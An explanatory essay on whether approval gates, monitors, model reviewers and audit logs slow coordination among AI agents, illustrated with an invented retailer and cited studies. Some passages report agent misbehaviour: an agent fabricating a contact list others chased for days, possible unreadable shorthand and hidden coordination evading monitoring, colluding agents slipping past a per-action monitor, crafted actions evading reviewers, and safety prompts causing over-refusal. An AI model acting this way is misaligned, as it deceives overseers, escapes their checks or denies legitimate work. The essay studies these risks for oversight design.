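# Oversight and coordination speed in multi-agent AI systems: whether stronger constraints must slow agents down

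## What constraints and coordination mean in a multi-agent AI system

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that work on linked tasks, so that what one agent does can change what another does next. Each agent runs a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict how a text continues. The model runs in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in three steps: the model produces a plan, acts through its tools, and takes in the outcome before starting again. Ordinary software around the model turns its text into actions, such as a database query or a bank transfer, and returns the results as new text. This software can also hold an action back until somebody allows it, and most constraints on agents apply at this point.

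OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* advises developers to get as much as they can out of a single agent first, and to divide the work among several agents only when the instructions have too many branches or the agent keeps picking the wrong tool.

Suppose a retailer has reached that point and runs ten agents. One is the orchestrator, which divides each task among the others and collects their results. Four handle refunds: one reads customers' messages, one looks up orders, one compares the request with the returns policy and one sends the money. Four more handle suppliers by reading invoices, matching them against purchase orders, keeping the suppliers' bank details and making the payments. The tenth keeps the ledger. A single employee in the finance department, the approver, can decide on anything the agents propose. On an ordinary day the company sends 400 refunds and makes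 100 supplier payments. The company and its figures are invented, but OpenAI's guide lists large refunds and payments among the actions that should trigger human oversight until an agent has proved reliable.

### Orchestrators, peers and handoffs

The retailer can connect its agents in two basic ways. If the orchestrator stays in charge, it calls the order-lookup agent much as it would call a search tool, gets an answer and remains responsible for the reply to the customer. If the agents work as peers, the agent that reads messages passes the whole case and the conversation so far to the refund agent, then takes no further part. Developers call this one-way transfer of control a handoff. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* describes the choice as deciding which agent owns the final answer. Many real systems mix the two approaches.

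The arrangement of agents matters for oversight because it determines where a check can go and what a later investigator will find. In a chain of agents, every handoff is a natural checkpoint and the record is sequential, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026); a system in which any agent can address any other is the most flexible and the hardest to audit. An orchestrator gives the company one place to monitor but is also a single point of failure, since the other agents generally see only their own part of the task. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that an orchestrator's weaknesses can become bottlenecks for the whole system. Adding agents also adds places that seem to need a check, which is one reason OpenAI's documentation tells developers not to split the work too early.

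Coordination means dividing up work, passing it on, waiting for other agents and combining the results, none of which a lone agent needs to do. It often goes wrong even without oversight. In a study by Cemri and colleagues, which Reid and colleagues cite, roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from miscoordination between agents, for instance when one agent withheld information or failed to ask for a missing detail. Any estimate of how much constraints impair coordination has to account for the miscoordination that already happens without them.

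### Approval, permission limits, monitoring and records

People use the word "oversight" for arrangements that make very different demands on a group of agents.

Approval is a decision about one proposed action, which waits for that decision at a point called a gate. In a simple version from OpenAI's developer documentation, the programmer marks a tool, such as one that cancels orders, as needing approval. The model can still propose a cancellation, but the run then pauses until a person approves or rejects it. An automated check or a model reviewer can also make the decision. An automated check applies a fixed rule in ordinary software, for example that no refund may exceed the price paid. A model reviewer is a second language model that judges the proposal. Either can escalate, which means passing the decision to a higher authority, and at the retailer the final authority is the approver.

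Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that besides allowing or blocking an action, a control system should be able to rewrite it, let it proceed with fewer permissions, or hold it until some condition is met. Tallam wants these options because blocking everything suspicious makes agents useless and blocking nothing makes them unsafe. If the refund agent proposes $90 where the policy gives $80, correcting the figure takes less work than refusing and starting again.

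An enforced permission limit requires no fresh judgement. The refund agent holds no credentials for the supplier account, so an attempt to pay a supplier fails at once without review. Within its limits, an agent has delegated authority, which means it can act without asking each time. This authority can leak when one agent acts for another. The invoice reader, which has no power to pay anyone, could ask the payment agent to do it, and the payment agent might treat the request as sanctioned merely because it came from inside the system. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. Tallam's remedy is to give an agent only the permissions that everyone in the chain above it also holds. If the approver can authorise refunds of any size, the orchestrator can authorise up to $500, and the refund agent has the technical means to send $2,000, then the refund agent can send at most $500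 when acting on the orchestrator's request.

Monitoring means watching actions as they happen. By itself it doesn't delay or prevent them, but it lets someone intervene. Monitoring can be hard to distinguish from a gate. OpenAI's software, for example, lets a developer run a check in parallel with the agent, which stops if the check finds a violation. This saves time when the request is acceptable, but wastes any work done before a violation is found.

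Finally, audit records show which agent acted, on whose authority and with what information. They make after-the-fact audit possible, which means examining actions that have already taken effect. The value of such an audit depends on whether anyone can still undo the action. Tallam marks the point at which a tool call leaves the system and begins to affect the outside world. Until then, the call can be stopped within the system. Afterwards, someone has to compensate for its effects, which for the retailer means asking a customer to send money back.

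### The parts of constraint depth

Constraint depth is how much oversight an action must go through. It has four parts: how many checks happen in sequence, what share of actions they cover, how high in the hierarchy the approver is, and whether the check comes before or after the action. You can't determine any of these by counting rules, since the retailer could apply four rules in either of two ways.

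Under a stacked plan, all four rules apply to supplier payments. Software compares the amount with the purchase order, a model reviewer reads the invoice, a second model reviewer looks for duplicates, and the approver signs. Under a spread plan, software refuses any refund above the price paid and any payment to a bank account not on the supplier list. The same night, a model reviewer goes through all the refunds and payments that went out.

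| | Stacked plan | Spread plan |
|---|---|---|
| Gates in series | Four for a payment, none for a refund | One for either |
| Share of the day's 500 actions covered | 20% | 100% |
| Highest authority | The human approver | A model reviewer |
| Timing | Always before the money leaves | Once before, once after |

A customer who falsely claims that a product was faulty and asks for exactly the price paid gets the money under both plans. Under the stacked plan, the claim is never checked. Under the spread plan, a check that night may catch it, but too late to stop the transfer. A genuine supplier would find it much harder to get an inflated invoice paid under the stacked plan. However, a hundred payments a day wait for one person under that plan, while none do under the spread plan. Which company is more tightly constrained depends on which part of constraint depth is meant.

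Approval gates can also accumulate unintentionally. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* guide explains that when one agent calls another as a tool, both the call and the tools the second agent then uses can require approval. The approver may then have to review a single payment twice.

*When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (Fei, Guo and Xiao, 2026) measures part of this with gate density, the number of gates divided by the number of stages in the workflow. The paper models groups of agents on historical governments. Two of its designs have gates, one with one gate in six stages (a density of 0.17) and the other with five in nine (0.56). Gate density is useful for comparing workflows, but it doesn't show who decides at a gate or what happens after a refusal. A refusal sends the work back for revision in the one-gate design and ends the task in the five-gate design. Sending work back can create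 a gate loop, in which a gate keeps returning the work and it never gets through. If the retailer's policy check rejects a request for lack of a receipt, and the message-reading agent keeps resubmitting the same request without one, the exchange will repeat until it reaches the software's step limit.

### Why speed alone is a poor measure

Coordination efficiency means the amount of correct, permitted work completed per unit of time, computation and human attention, so measuring it takes several metrics. A payment that is sent in two seconds but breaks the company's rules doesn't count as completed work, because somebody has to discover it, recover the money and pay the right party.

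Elapsed time is the time from the start of a task to its end, including waiting. The step count is the number of stages the system runs through. Tokens are the units of text a model processes, typically a word or part of one, and serve as a proxy for how much computation the system uses. These three measures describe inputs. Valid completions are tasks that end in a correct and permitted result. False denials are refusals of actions that the system should have allowed, and the escalation rate is the share of decisions that go to a higher authority.

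It is easy to see with invented numbers why no single measure will do. Let the ten agents handle 500 requests in an hour with no checks, and let 25 of the resulting payments be forbidden. With checks, the same requests take 75 minutes; the checks stop all 25 but also refuse ten legitimate ones. Valid completions per hour fall from 475 to 372, so the checks look like a bad bargain. Now suppose that recovering a forbidden payment takes the approver twenty minutes and reversing a false denial takes five. The unchecked system has used up more than eight hours of the approver's time, the checked one fifty minutes. (Different assumptions would tip the balance the other way.)

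Real results show the same tension between using few steps and getting the work done. On 23 office-type tasks with the model MiniMax M2.5, Fei and colleagues found that a single agent used one step and about 9,000 tokens per task. It earned 31.1% of the available score and scored zero on 15 tasks. A ten-agent design with one gate used 5.9 steps and 92,000 tokens per task, earned 88.2%, and never scored zero. The single agent used fewer steps and fewer tokens per point, but a company that needs the tasks done would not choose it. This comparison doesn't show that the gate caused the gain, because the larger design also added nine agents. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent came out well ahead.

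Agents can also be busy, as measured by steps or tokens, without accomplishing anything. Reid and colleagues describe an episode from 2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. OpenAI's o3 made up a contact list of 93 people, and another agent created an empty file with a matching name. Four agents then searched for the list for four days, while people repeatedly told them that it did not exist.

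Human attention is the hardest input to measure. A low escalation rate might mean that difficult cases are rare, or that the gate fails to escalate them. Reid and colleagues suggest tracking how long requests have been waiting for approval, how long reviewers spend on each decision and how often they override the system. They also suggest planting known errors among the requests and counting how many the reviewer catches, which is the most direct way to tell a careful reviewer from one who approves requests without checking them.

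### When the agents belong to different organisations

One company controls all ten of the retailer's agents. Even a connected system within one company was ahead of common practice in mid-2026, when Reid and colleagues at Australia's Gradient Institute consulted businesses for their August report to the Australian government. Organisations often had several agents but rarely connected them on purpose. The main exception was coding tools that start helper agents.

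The report sorts multi-agent systems into three tiers by the weakest governance shared by any two interacting agents. Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent and can set any rules it likes. Under federated governance, several organisations share an environment and an agreed set of rules, but none controls the whole. Open environments have no central authority, and distrust is the default between unfamiliar agents. A company can leave the first tier without noticing. For example, if a retailer's supplier starts using its own agent for invoice correspondence, or a customer sends an AI browser to ask for a refund, the retailer's system now includes an agent that the retailer does not govern.

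Inside the company, an administrator can correct a mistaken ledger entry and read every agent's log. But once the payment agent has accepted a price from a supplier's agent, the retailer cannot withdraw on its own, and half of the record is on the supplier's computers. Auditing afterward is then much less useful for repairing mistakes, so more of the checking has to happen before an agent acts, when it can delay the work. The retailer also has less reason to trust incoming messages without checking them.

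The question is whether stronger constraints must slow a group of agents down, where speed means the rate at which the group completes correct and permitted work. One view is that they must, because every gate adds work or waiting, and human attention does not grow with the number of agents. Another is that constraints can slow the group only slightly, or even speed it up, because a check that stops an error early saves the agents the work of acting on it. A third is that there is no general answer, because the effect depends on the task, the model and where the checks are placed.

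## The case that oversight must slow coordination

The case that oversight must slow a group of agents starts with human approval. A company can add an agent in minutes, but it has to hire someone to review more requests. On this view, replacing the human approver with software wouldn't remove every source of delay. Some work has to be handled one item at a time however many agents there are, extra checks block good actions along with bad ones, and the plain language that lets people read agents' messages may be a slow way for agents to communicate.

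### Waiting for one approver

Suppose the retailer sends nearly all its refunds and payments to its approver. The ten agents together produce an average of 60 requests an hour. The approver needs an average of 50 seconds for each request, so it can decide 72 an hour. The requests arrive at random. In some minutes none comes and the approver sits idle, while in others four come and three have to wait. The approver can't save the idle minutes for later, so a line forms even though capacity exceeds demand.

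Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average delay. Let λ be the number of requests that arrive in an average hour, and μ the number the approver can decide in an hour. If arrivals are random and decision times vary widely around their average (the textbook assumption is an exponential distribution), the average time from request to decision is

T = 1/(μ − λ)

With λ = 60 and μ = 72, T is a twelfth of an hour, or 5 minutes. The decision takes 50 seconds and the rest is waiting. An eleventh agent raises λ to 66 and T to 10 minutes, so 10% more work doubles the delay. A twelfth agent raises λ to 72, which equals μ. The approver could then keep up only by never being idle, which is impossible when requests arrive at random, so the line grows without limit.

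Some requests also take much longer than the average. Under the same assumptions, about 5% take more than 15 minutes with ten agents, and about 22% do with eleven.

Refusals lengthen the line if agents revise and resubmit the requests. Suppose the approver returns one request in ten, and revised requests are as likely to be returned as new ones. The 60 requests an hour become 67, and a decision takes 11 minutes to arrive on average. If the approver returns one in six, the 60 become 72 and the line never clears, even though no one has added an agent. *Queue & AI* (2026), which models tasks arriving at a human team, treats rework as a feedback stream. It also shows that AI assistance can cut the average human time per task and still lengthen the average wait. The wait depends on the variation in decision times as well as their average, since one twenty-minute dispute delays every request behind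 it. Software that helps with the easy requests therefore may not shorten the line.

*SARC* (2026), a framework for building governance into the design of agent systems, extends the calculation to several approvers and treats escalation as too slow to be useful if the expected wait is longer than the time in which someone can still easily undo the action. The company must then hire more approvers, escalate fewer actions, or refuse that class of action. All of these remedies are consistent with the view that oversight always requires a sacrifice, because they mean more spending on wages, weaker oversight or lost work. The approver could also hurry, but might then tire and approve requests without reading them.

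### Work that must go one item at a time

Perfectly even arrivals would shorten the line but leave another limit in place. Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl set out in 1967, concerns jobs that several processors share. Extra processors speed up only the part of the job that they can divide. If a share s of the work must pass one item at a time, N agents can finish at most

1/(s + (1 − s)/N)

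times faster than one agent.

Suppose a batch of refunds would occupy one agent for 100 minutes, including 10 minutes of approvals that one person has to give in turn, so the serial fraction s is 0.1. Ten agents can cut the other 90 minutes to 9, so the batch takes 19 minutes and the speed-up is 5.3. With a hundred agents the speed-up is still only 9.2, and no number of agents can raise it past 10. If approvals take only one of the 100 minutes, s is 0.01, and ten agents finish the batch in 10.9 minutes, a speed-up of 9.2. The limit in that case is 100.

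Better models make this limit tighter. Suppose a new model cuts the agents' work from 90 minutes to 9, while the approvals still take 10. The whole batch now takes 19 minutes instead of 100, but approvals account for 53% of that time, up from 10%. Even an unlimited supply of agents could not double the speed of the 19-minute job.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) makes the same argument about people working with AI. Agents correspond to Amdahl's processors, and the work that is new enough to need human judgement is the part that can't be divided. The paper also mentions a counterpoint, Gustafson's law, which holds that people can use extra processors to do more work in the same time instead of finishing a fixed job sooner. The retailer could let its agents handle more customers, but this helps only if the extra work needs little approval. If every additional refund goes to the same person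 for approval, the undivided part grows along with the rest.

Amdahl's law seems to hold for language models. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of one to five agents, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2, on coding jobs of twenty subtasks each. Jobs whose subtasks were nearly all independent gained most from extra agents, with an average speed-up of 2.2. Jobs in which most subtasks had to wait for earlier ones gained almost nothing. Even on the independent jobs, the teams overall fell short of Amdahl's limit, though the shortfall was not significant for Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone. The experiments had no approver and the waiting came from dependencies between subtasks, so the results confirm the limit but do not show how much an approval gate adds to s.

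Work can also pile up where agents combine their results. In 12-hour simulations, Anthropic found that a smaller share of proposed code changes made it into the shared code as the number of agents rose from 10 to 80. The share fell steeply for two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which opened 876 and 980 proposals with 80 agents and closed few of them. Newer models closed most of theirs, so large groups don't always build up a backlog. But human approvers don't improve with each new model, so the case that oversight must slow coordination is strongest where a person must decide.

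### What extra gates refuse

The gates described so far are slow but always make the right decision. Real reviewers make mistakes, and the way a company arranges them determines which mistakes get through. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two arrangements. In a hierarchy, every reviewer must approve a proposal in turn. In a polyarchy, approval from any one reviewer is enough. If two reviewers each independently accept a proposal with probability p, the hierarchy accepts it with probability p² and the polyarchy with probability 1 − (1 − p)². The polyarchy's probability is higher by 2p(1 − p), so it accepts more good proposals and more bad ones. The two arrangements would give the same results if reviewers never erred.

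The same arithmetic applies to three gates in series. If each gate approves 95% of good actions and 20% of bad ones, and their errors are independent, all three approve 86% (0.95³) of the good actions and 0.8% (0.2³) of the bad. The last two columns of the table apply these rates to the retailer's 500 daily actions, assuming, as before, that 25 of them are forbidden.

| | Good actions approved | Bad actions approved | Good actions refused, out of 475 | Bad actions approved, out of 25 |
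|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gate | 95% | 20% | 24 | 5 |
| Three gates, all must approve | 86% | 0.8% | 68 | Fewer than 1 |
| Three gates, any one is enough | 99.99% | 49% | Fewer than 1 | 12 |

Using three gates in series instead of one stops about five more bad actions a day but also blocks 44 more good ones, or roughly nine for each extra bad action stopped. It also adds the time that two more reviews take. This may be worthwhile for a large supplier payment, but it is hard to justify for an $80 refund.

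Sah and Stiglitz also show that the better the incoming proposals, the better a polyarchy does relative to a hierarchy. So if a company keeps the same gates while its agents improve, the gates refuse more good actions for each bad one they stop. For example, if the retailer's agents propose only five forbidden actions a day instead of 25, the two additional gates refuse about 48 good actions for each extra bad one they stop.

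These figures depend on the reviewers making different mistakes. If all three make the same mistakes, the second and third gates triple the review time without changing any decision. The series then approves 95% of good actions and 20% of bad ones, just as one gate would. False denials fall back to 24 a day, but the extra protection against bad actions is lost. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, proved a general version of this result for Sah and Stiglitz's problem. As the correlation between reviewers' errors approaches its maximum, a committee of any fixed size behaves like a single reviewer, however many approvals it requires.

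Language models are often far from independent when they review work. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether factual claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to questions were correct. Repeated samples from the same model had a median correlation of 1.00, where 0 means independence. Openly available models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten model judges supplied about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Better reviewers may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports higher correlation among more accurate models, and among models from the same developer.

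*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often gates for agents' actions make the same errors, using 560 actions that should be blocked. Two Claude models each missed 10.5% of the actions. Both missed the same action 5.2% of the time, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. An automated check missed 13.4% alone, but pairing it with one of the models reduced misses to 1.3%, almost exactly the rate expected from independent errors.

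An automated check like Yang's needs no person and can serve many agents at once, so it could answer the objection, but only where someone has written a suitable rule. Yang's check missed 53% of a set of cases about cloud services and software infrastructure, which its rules did not target. None of the cases came from an attacker who was adapting to the gates. A company is likely to want a person to judge unfamiliar actions that no rule covers, and agents would then have to wait in line for approval again.

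### Messages that people can read

If a company replaced its approval gates with monitoring and after-the-fact audits, agents would no longer have to wait for approval. But both methods need records that somebody can understand, and keeping agents' messages readable may itself make coordination less efficient.

Language models represent information as long lists of numbers. To tell another agent something, a model turns part of this information into text, one token at a time, and the receiving model turns the text back into numbers, which may lose some detail. If two agents could pass the numbers directly, or use a private shorthand, they might need fewer steps and lose less. For example, the retailer's order-lookup agent might replace a paragraph about a late delivery with a short code that the refund agent interprets correctly, but an investigator who later opened the log would find only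 the code.

If developers reward a group of agents for finishing quickly with few tokens, and don't also reward clarity, the agents could develop a shorthand that people can't read, even if no one intended it. Reid and colleagues raise several concerns about multi-agent systems, including communication that drifts beyond what people can read and hidden coordination that evades monitoring. To prevent either, a company has to require readable messages and give up any speed that unreadable ones would have brought.

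It is uncertain how much speed agents would lose by keeping their messages readable, and this is the least well supported part of the case. Ordinary language also has practical advantages for agents. Models from different developers all handle it, and engineers can find and fix a misunderstanding that they can read. A private code might also break whenever the company replaced a model. Still, if a faster unreadable format does work, the company can't avoid the slowdown by moving its checks to after the action, because an auditor needs to read the messages as much as an approver does.

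### An experiment on caution and cooperation

Instructions to be careful can also make agents less willing to cooperate. The best-known measurement is in *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (2025), for which Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues simulated a research laboratory with seven agents, including a project manager, a literature specialist and a robot technician. The agents ran on one of five OpenAI models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations, all now more than two years old. Once the agents had begun work, the researchers sent a harmful instruction to one of them and watched whether it spread through the group and led to the harmful outcome. They ran each combination of model and defence 36 times and defined robustness as the share of runs without that outcome.

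One type of defence was a general safety instruction. The passive version told every agent to beware of suspicious messages, and the active version also told them to alert the others. The second type was a planted memory, in which the researchers added to each agent's history a false record of receiving and refusing a different harmful instruction. In the active version, the record also showed the agent warning its colleagues.

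Peigné and colleagues measured cooperation by giving agents unusual but harmless requests partway through ordinary work and recording how often the agents complied.

| Defence | Robustness | Harmless unusual requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Safety instruction, passive | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Safety instruction, active | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Planted memory, refusal only | 83.3% | 87.5% |
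| Planted memory, refusal and warning | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The safety instructions raised robustness by about eleven points but lowered acceptance by 26 to 35 points. With one version of GPT-4o, the active instruction raised robustness from 80.6% to 100% and cut acceptance from 91.7% to 16.7%. At the retailer, a customer whose bank card has expired might reasonably ask for a refund to a new card. A refund agent that turns down most such requests avoids a certain kind of fraud but leaves much legitimate work undone.

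The best reply to this argument comes from the same data. Planted memories with a warning matched or slightly exceeded the robustness of the instructions, and acceptance stayed where it had been without any defence. The difference in robustness (90.0% against 87.8%) is within the margin of error, while the difference in acceptance is far outside it. One plausible explanation is that a worked example shows a model what a harmful request looks like, whereas a general warning does not, so the model rejects too many requests. Whatever the reason, the lower acceptance in this experiment came from a particular way of making agents cautious and was not necessary for greater robustness.

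The results also varied across models. Both safety instructions made GPT-3.5 Turbo less robust, and the memory of a simple refusal did not help GPT-4o mini, which stayed at 50%. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that accepting odd requests is only a proxy for cooperation. They did not measure whether the cautious groups finished less of their shared work or took longer to do it.

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on newer models. The closest later test is in *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), which measured completed tasks instead of odd requests. Under an orchestrator, agents running GPT-5.4 completed 90.5% of harmless browser tasks without a safety prompt and 94.2% with one. The difference is not statistically significant, but there is no sign of the large loss seen in the older models.

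*ORBIT* found that agents performed worse under a more restrictive design, in which a separate quarantined model reads whatever their tools return and passes on only a summary. This keeps hidden instructions from reaching the agents directly, but the summaries also leave out useful detail. On a set of coding tasks, the share of problems the agents solved fell by 9.2 percentage points, whether or not anyone was attacking. A safeguard that limits what agents can tell one another can therefore make them worse at their work.

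A monitor that could block individual actions had a less visible effect. It wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of the harmless coding tasks. The agents tried another approach each time, and their completion rate did not change measurably. But retries take time and computation even when the task succeeds. The monitor cut the success rate of attacks by a single compromised agent from 72% to 12%. When Hagag and colleagues made the monitor less strict, it wrongly blocked fewer actions, but the attack success rate rose to 30%.

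The monitor made no difference when two agents colluded, because each agent's actions looked innocent on their own. Catching collusion may require a reviewer that compares what different agents are doing. If checks have to cover combinations of agents, the amount of checking could grow faster than the number of agents, since ten agents form 45 pairs and twenty form 190.

Safer designs don't always complete less work, however. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) compared ways of organising GPT-4o agents on browser tasks in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*. A single agent carried out 10% of harmful requests and completed 92.9% of harmless tasks. With an orchestrator that took back control after every action, the agents carried out only 3% of harmful requests and completed the same share of harmless tasks, though handing control back and forth presumably took extra steps.

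### What the argument takes for granted

The waiting-line calculation holds the number of approvers fixed. If the retailer gives its twelve agents a second approver who works at the same speed and shares the same line, the average time to a decision drops from unlimited to 67 seconds. The company still pays for oversight through the second approver's wages, but coordination hardly slows.

The argument also assumes that work stops during each check. An agent that starts on another customer while it waits loses little, and as long as the approver can handle 60 requests an hour, the five-minute delay doesn't reduce the number of decisions made each hour. The delay does add up when each step depends on the one before, so a purchase that needs three approvals in turn spends fifteen minutes waiting. Amdahl's law has the same limitation, because an approval counts as work that can't be split up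 only if the other agents can't do anything useful in the meantime.

Finally, the argument includes the time a gate takes but omits the rework it saves. At the retailer's earlier rates, three of the 60 hourly requests are forbidden, and without a gate the approver would spend the full hour recovering them, at 20 minutes each. Reviewing all 60 requests takes 50 minutes, so a gate that never erred would save the approver ten minutes an hour. With the error rates used earlier, the gate approves a fifth of forbidden requests and refuses a twentieth of permitted ones. The approver would then spend another 12 minutes an hour recovering the forbidden payments and about 14 reversing the false denials, at five minutes each. The total is about 76 minutes an hour, more than with no gate.

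## The case that constraints can cost little or save time

In the last calculation, the approver spent 50 of 76 minutes an hour reading requests. If software made the same decisions with the same share of mistakes, only the 26 minutes spent correcting mistakes would remain, compared with 60 minutes spent recovering payments when there is no gate. People who think constraints can take little time or save it generalise from cases like this one. They argue that most checks need no person and take almost no time compared with the seconds a language model needs to choose an action. They also argue that stopping or correcting a bad step prevents later work, which can save more time than the check takes.

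### Checks that follow fixed rules

Software checks a refund against a rule by comparing a few values, such as the amount, the price paid and the agent's limit. McCann (2026), in *Intent-Driven Computing*, timed such comparisons in a system where programs can only propose actions and a separate layer decides whether to carry them out. Applying twenty rules typically took one microsecond, a millionth of a second. The whole procedure took a median of 535 microseconds, and more than 1,186 in one out of a hundred cases, because the system also wrote every decision to a log. The system did not wait for each entry to be safely on disk, which would have taken longer.

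Prifti, De Meo and Provetti (2026), in *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes*, timed a control system for agents that write software. Each policy check took under 50 microseconds, an audit entry took 127, and a checkpoint, from which interrupted work can resume, took 672. A complete task took 33.3 milliseconds longer with checks before and after the work than without them, which is 1.1% of a three-second model call. However, the test replaced every model call with a stand-in, including any that the checks would make, so the 33.3 milliseconds exclude the time a check would take if it used a model.

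In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, Zhou (2026) had a coordinator and four specialist agents, all running on Claude, carry out research tasks in runs of about a minute. For each of the seven tool calls in a run, software confirmed that the agent's tools still matched its certificate and added a signed record to a log. Over 90 runs, this took an average of about 10 milliseconds per run, less than 0.02% of the run time, and logging accounted for 91% of it. Zhou then raised the number of agents from five to twenty, using simulated tools. The added time stayed between 1.29 and 1.50 milliseconds per agent, so the total grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents, whereas a single extra agent doubled the wait for the human approver. Twenty agents produced only 33 log entries, which is too few to show how the log performs under heavy load.

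Figures from test systems also tend to be too low. *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) reports times for the same checks in an in-memory test program and a working product. Scanning a tool call for confidential content took 5 to 7 microseconds in the test program and 3.68 milliseconds in the product. Recording an audit entry took about 50 microseconds in memory and 6.34 milliseconds when the product wrote it to a database. Both were more than a hundred times slower in the product, but together they took only about 10 milliseconds, in a process where the model takes several seconds.

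A company can also put rules into the operating system, where an agent cannot get around them by arguing. In *ActPlane* (2026), 32 such rules added 1.9% to the running time of a replayed agent session, and 100 rules added at most 8.4% to heavier workloads. No rule fired during these tests, so the figures don't include any delay caused by refusing an agent's action.

All these times are for rules already written in a form that software can apply. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a system that starts from written instructions and uses a model to translate them into that form. The check takes 0.27 seconds, but the average total is 4.38 seconds per run, 92.5% of which is translation. The translation time doesn't grow with the length of the run, and a company could store the translation and reuse it.

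Quick rules can't settle every question. Software can confirm that the refund agent may send $80, but not that it understood the customer's message. Zhou argues that, for agents able to run arbitrary programs, the only general way to verify a result is to produce it again. Checking then takes at least as much computation as the original work, so at most half of the total computation is useful. With k independent verifiers, the useful share is at most 1/(k + 1). The argument is informal and describes the worst case, since many answers are much easier to check than to find. The company can also repeat the work while the agents carry on, which uses extra computation but avoids the wait.

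### Model reviewers

A model reviewer can judge whether an action makes sense for the task, but it needs time to read and write. Ge (2026), in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, had each of five models read a task and a proposed tool call, answer "allow" or "block", and add a sentence of explanation. The table gives results for 921 calls in English, about half of them attacks, such as actions that follow instructions hidden in a document.

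| Reviewer | Median delay (seconds) | Slowest 1% take more than (seconds) | Attacks caught | False denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.50 | 0.74 | 94.3% | 29.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.72 | 1.02 | 97.8% | 37.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.13 | 3.67 | 95.4% | 12.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.16 | 1.85 | 98.5% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.17 | 3.39 | 95.0% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, then GPT-4o-mini | 3.00 | 5.41 | 92.6% | 6.7% |

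In the last row, GPT-4o-mini reviews every action that Qwen3.5-9B refuses, and the action goes ahead if either model approves it. Sah and Stiglitz call this arrangement a polyarchy. As their theory predicts, it catches slightly fewer attacks than Qwen3.5-9B alone and refuses far fewer legitimate actions. The drawback is a typical delay of three seconds.

When Ge ran GPT-4o-mini as the reviewer with a sandbox, permission tokens and a log that wrote every entry to disk, the median delay was 980 milliseconds. The sandbox, tokens and log accounted for about 18 of those milliseconds. The protection shown in the table assumes that attackers do not know how the reviewer works. When Ge wrote 30 calls designed to evade review, the three models tested on them caught only 50% to 63%.

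Much of a reviewer's delay comes from writing its explanation. When Ge limited Qwen3.5-9B to ten tokens of output instead of fifty, its median time on the Chinese version of the test fell from 1.98 seconds to 0.30, and it still caught 96.3% of attacks, compared with 96.5% before. But the explanation is useful when a case goes to a person. The reviewer in *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) gives a reason with each decision and, if it is unsure, a question for the user. It takes 1.57 seconds per step, while the main agent, GPT-5.5, takes 3.75. A simpler model that only labels actions as safe or unsafe takes 0.15 seconds, but a person who then has to decide must read the whole case.

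The delay is not negligible when a system sends every action to a reviewer that adds 42% to each step. A company can avoid most of it by letting fixed checks settle the clear cases. In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a model reviewer takes 1.2 seconds per decision, so reviewing the two decisions in an average run would add 2.4 seconds. Earlier checks leave only 3.1% of decisions for the model, which cuts the average delay to 0.073 seconds per run.

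### What the averages leave out

A fast automated check can still create slow work for human approvers. In McCann's simulation, an agent handling 200 refund requests proposed 847 actions. The software allowed 423, refused 312 and escalated 112 to a person. At half a millisecond each, the 847 decisions took less than half a second. If the retailer's approver spent the usual 50 seconds on each escalation, those 112 cases would take 93 minutes. The number of refusals also depended on the limits. When McCann replayed the same actions with a refund limit of $1,000 instead of $500, the software allowed 89 of the 312 it had refused.

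A few slow tool calls can add more delay than thousands of quick ones. *TraceLab* (2026) examined 253,391 tool calls by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and measured the time each call took beyond the tool's own running time. The median was 0.13 seconds, but the average was 1.11 because one call in a hundred lost ten seconds or more. This extra time came to 77.8 hours, or 18.6% of the total. It includes ordinary tasks such as starting programs, and *TraceLab* suggests only as a hypothesis that the longest delays came from waiting for human or automatic approval.

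Logs can cause waiting too. To make tampering visible, many systems include in each log entry a fingerprint of the previous one, so that changing an old entry breaks the chain. The system must therefore finish one entry before it can complete the next. In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) warn that if agents have to wait for a signed entry, all their requests line up behind the end of the chain, and the slowest cases become much slower. The paper describes their own product and gives no measurements.

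Requests can queue for an audit log as they do for a human approver, though a log works far faster than a person. Ge found that an audit entry took 4.1 milliseconds to reach the disk on its own and 16.5 when the rest of the system was running. At 16.5 milliseconds, a log can take about 60 entries a second. That limit would have little effect on the retailer's agents, which make 60 requests an hour, but it might slow a company with many thousands of agents. Oswal and Cadeddu propose storing the request safely, letting the agent proceed and signing the entry a little later. The record is easier to alter during that interval, so they regard the choice as a security decision as well as a performance one.

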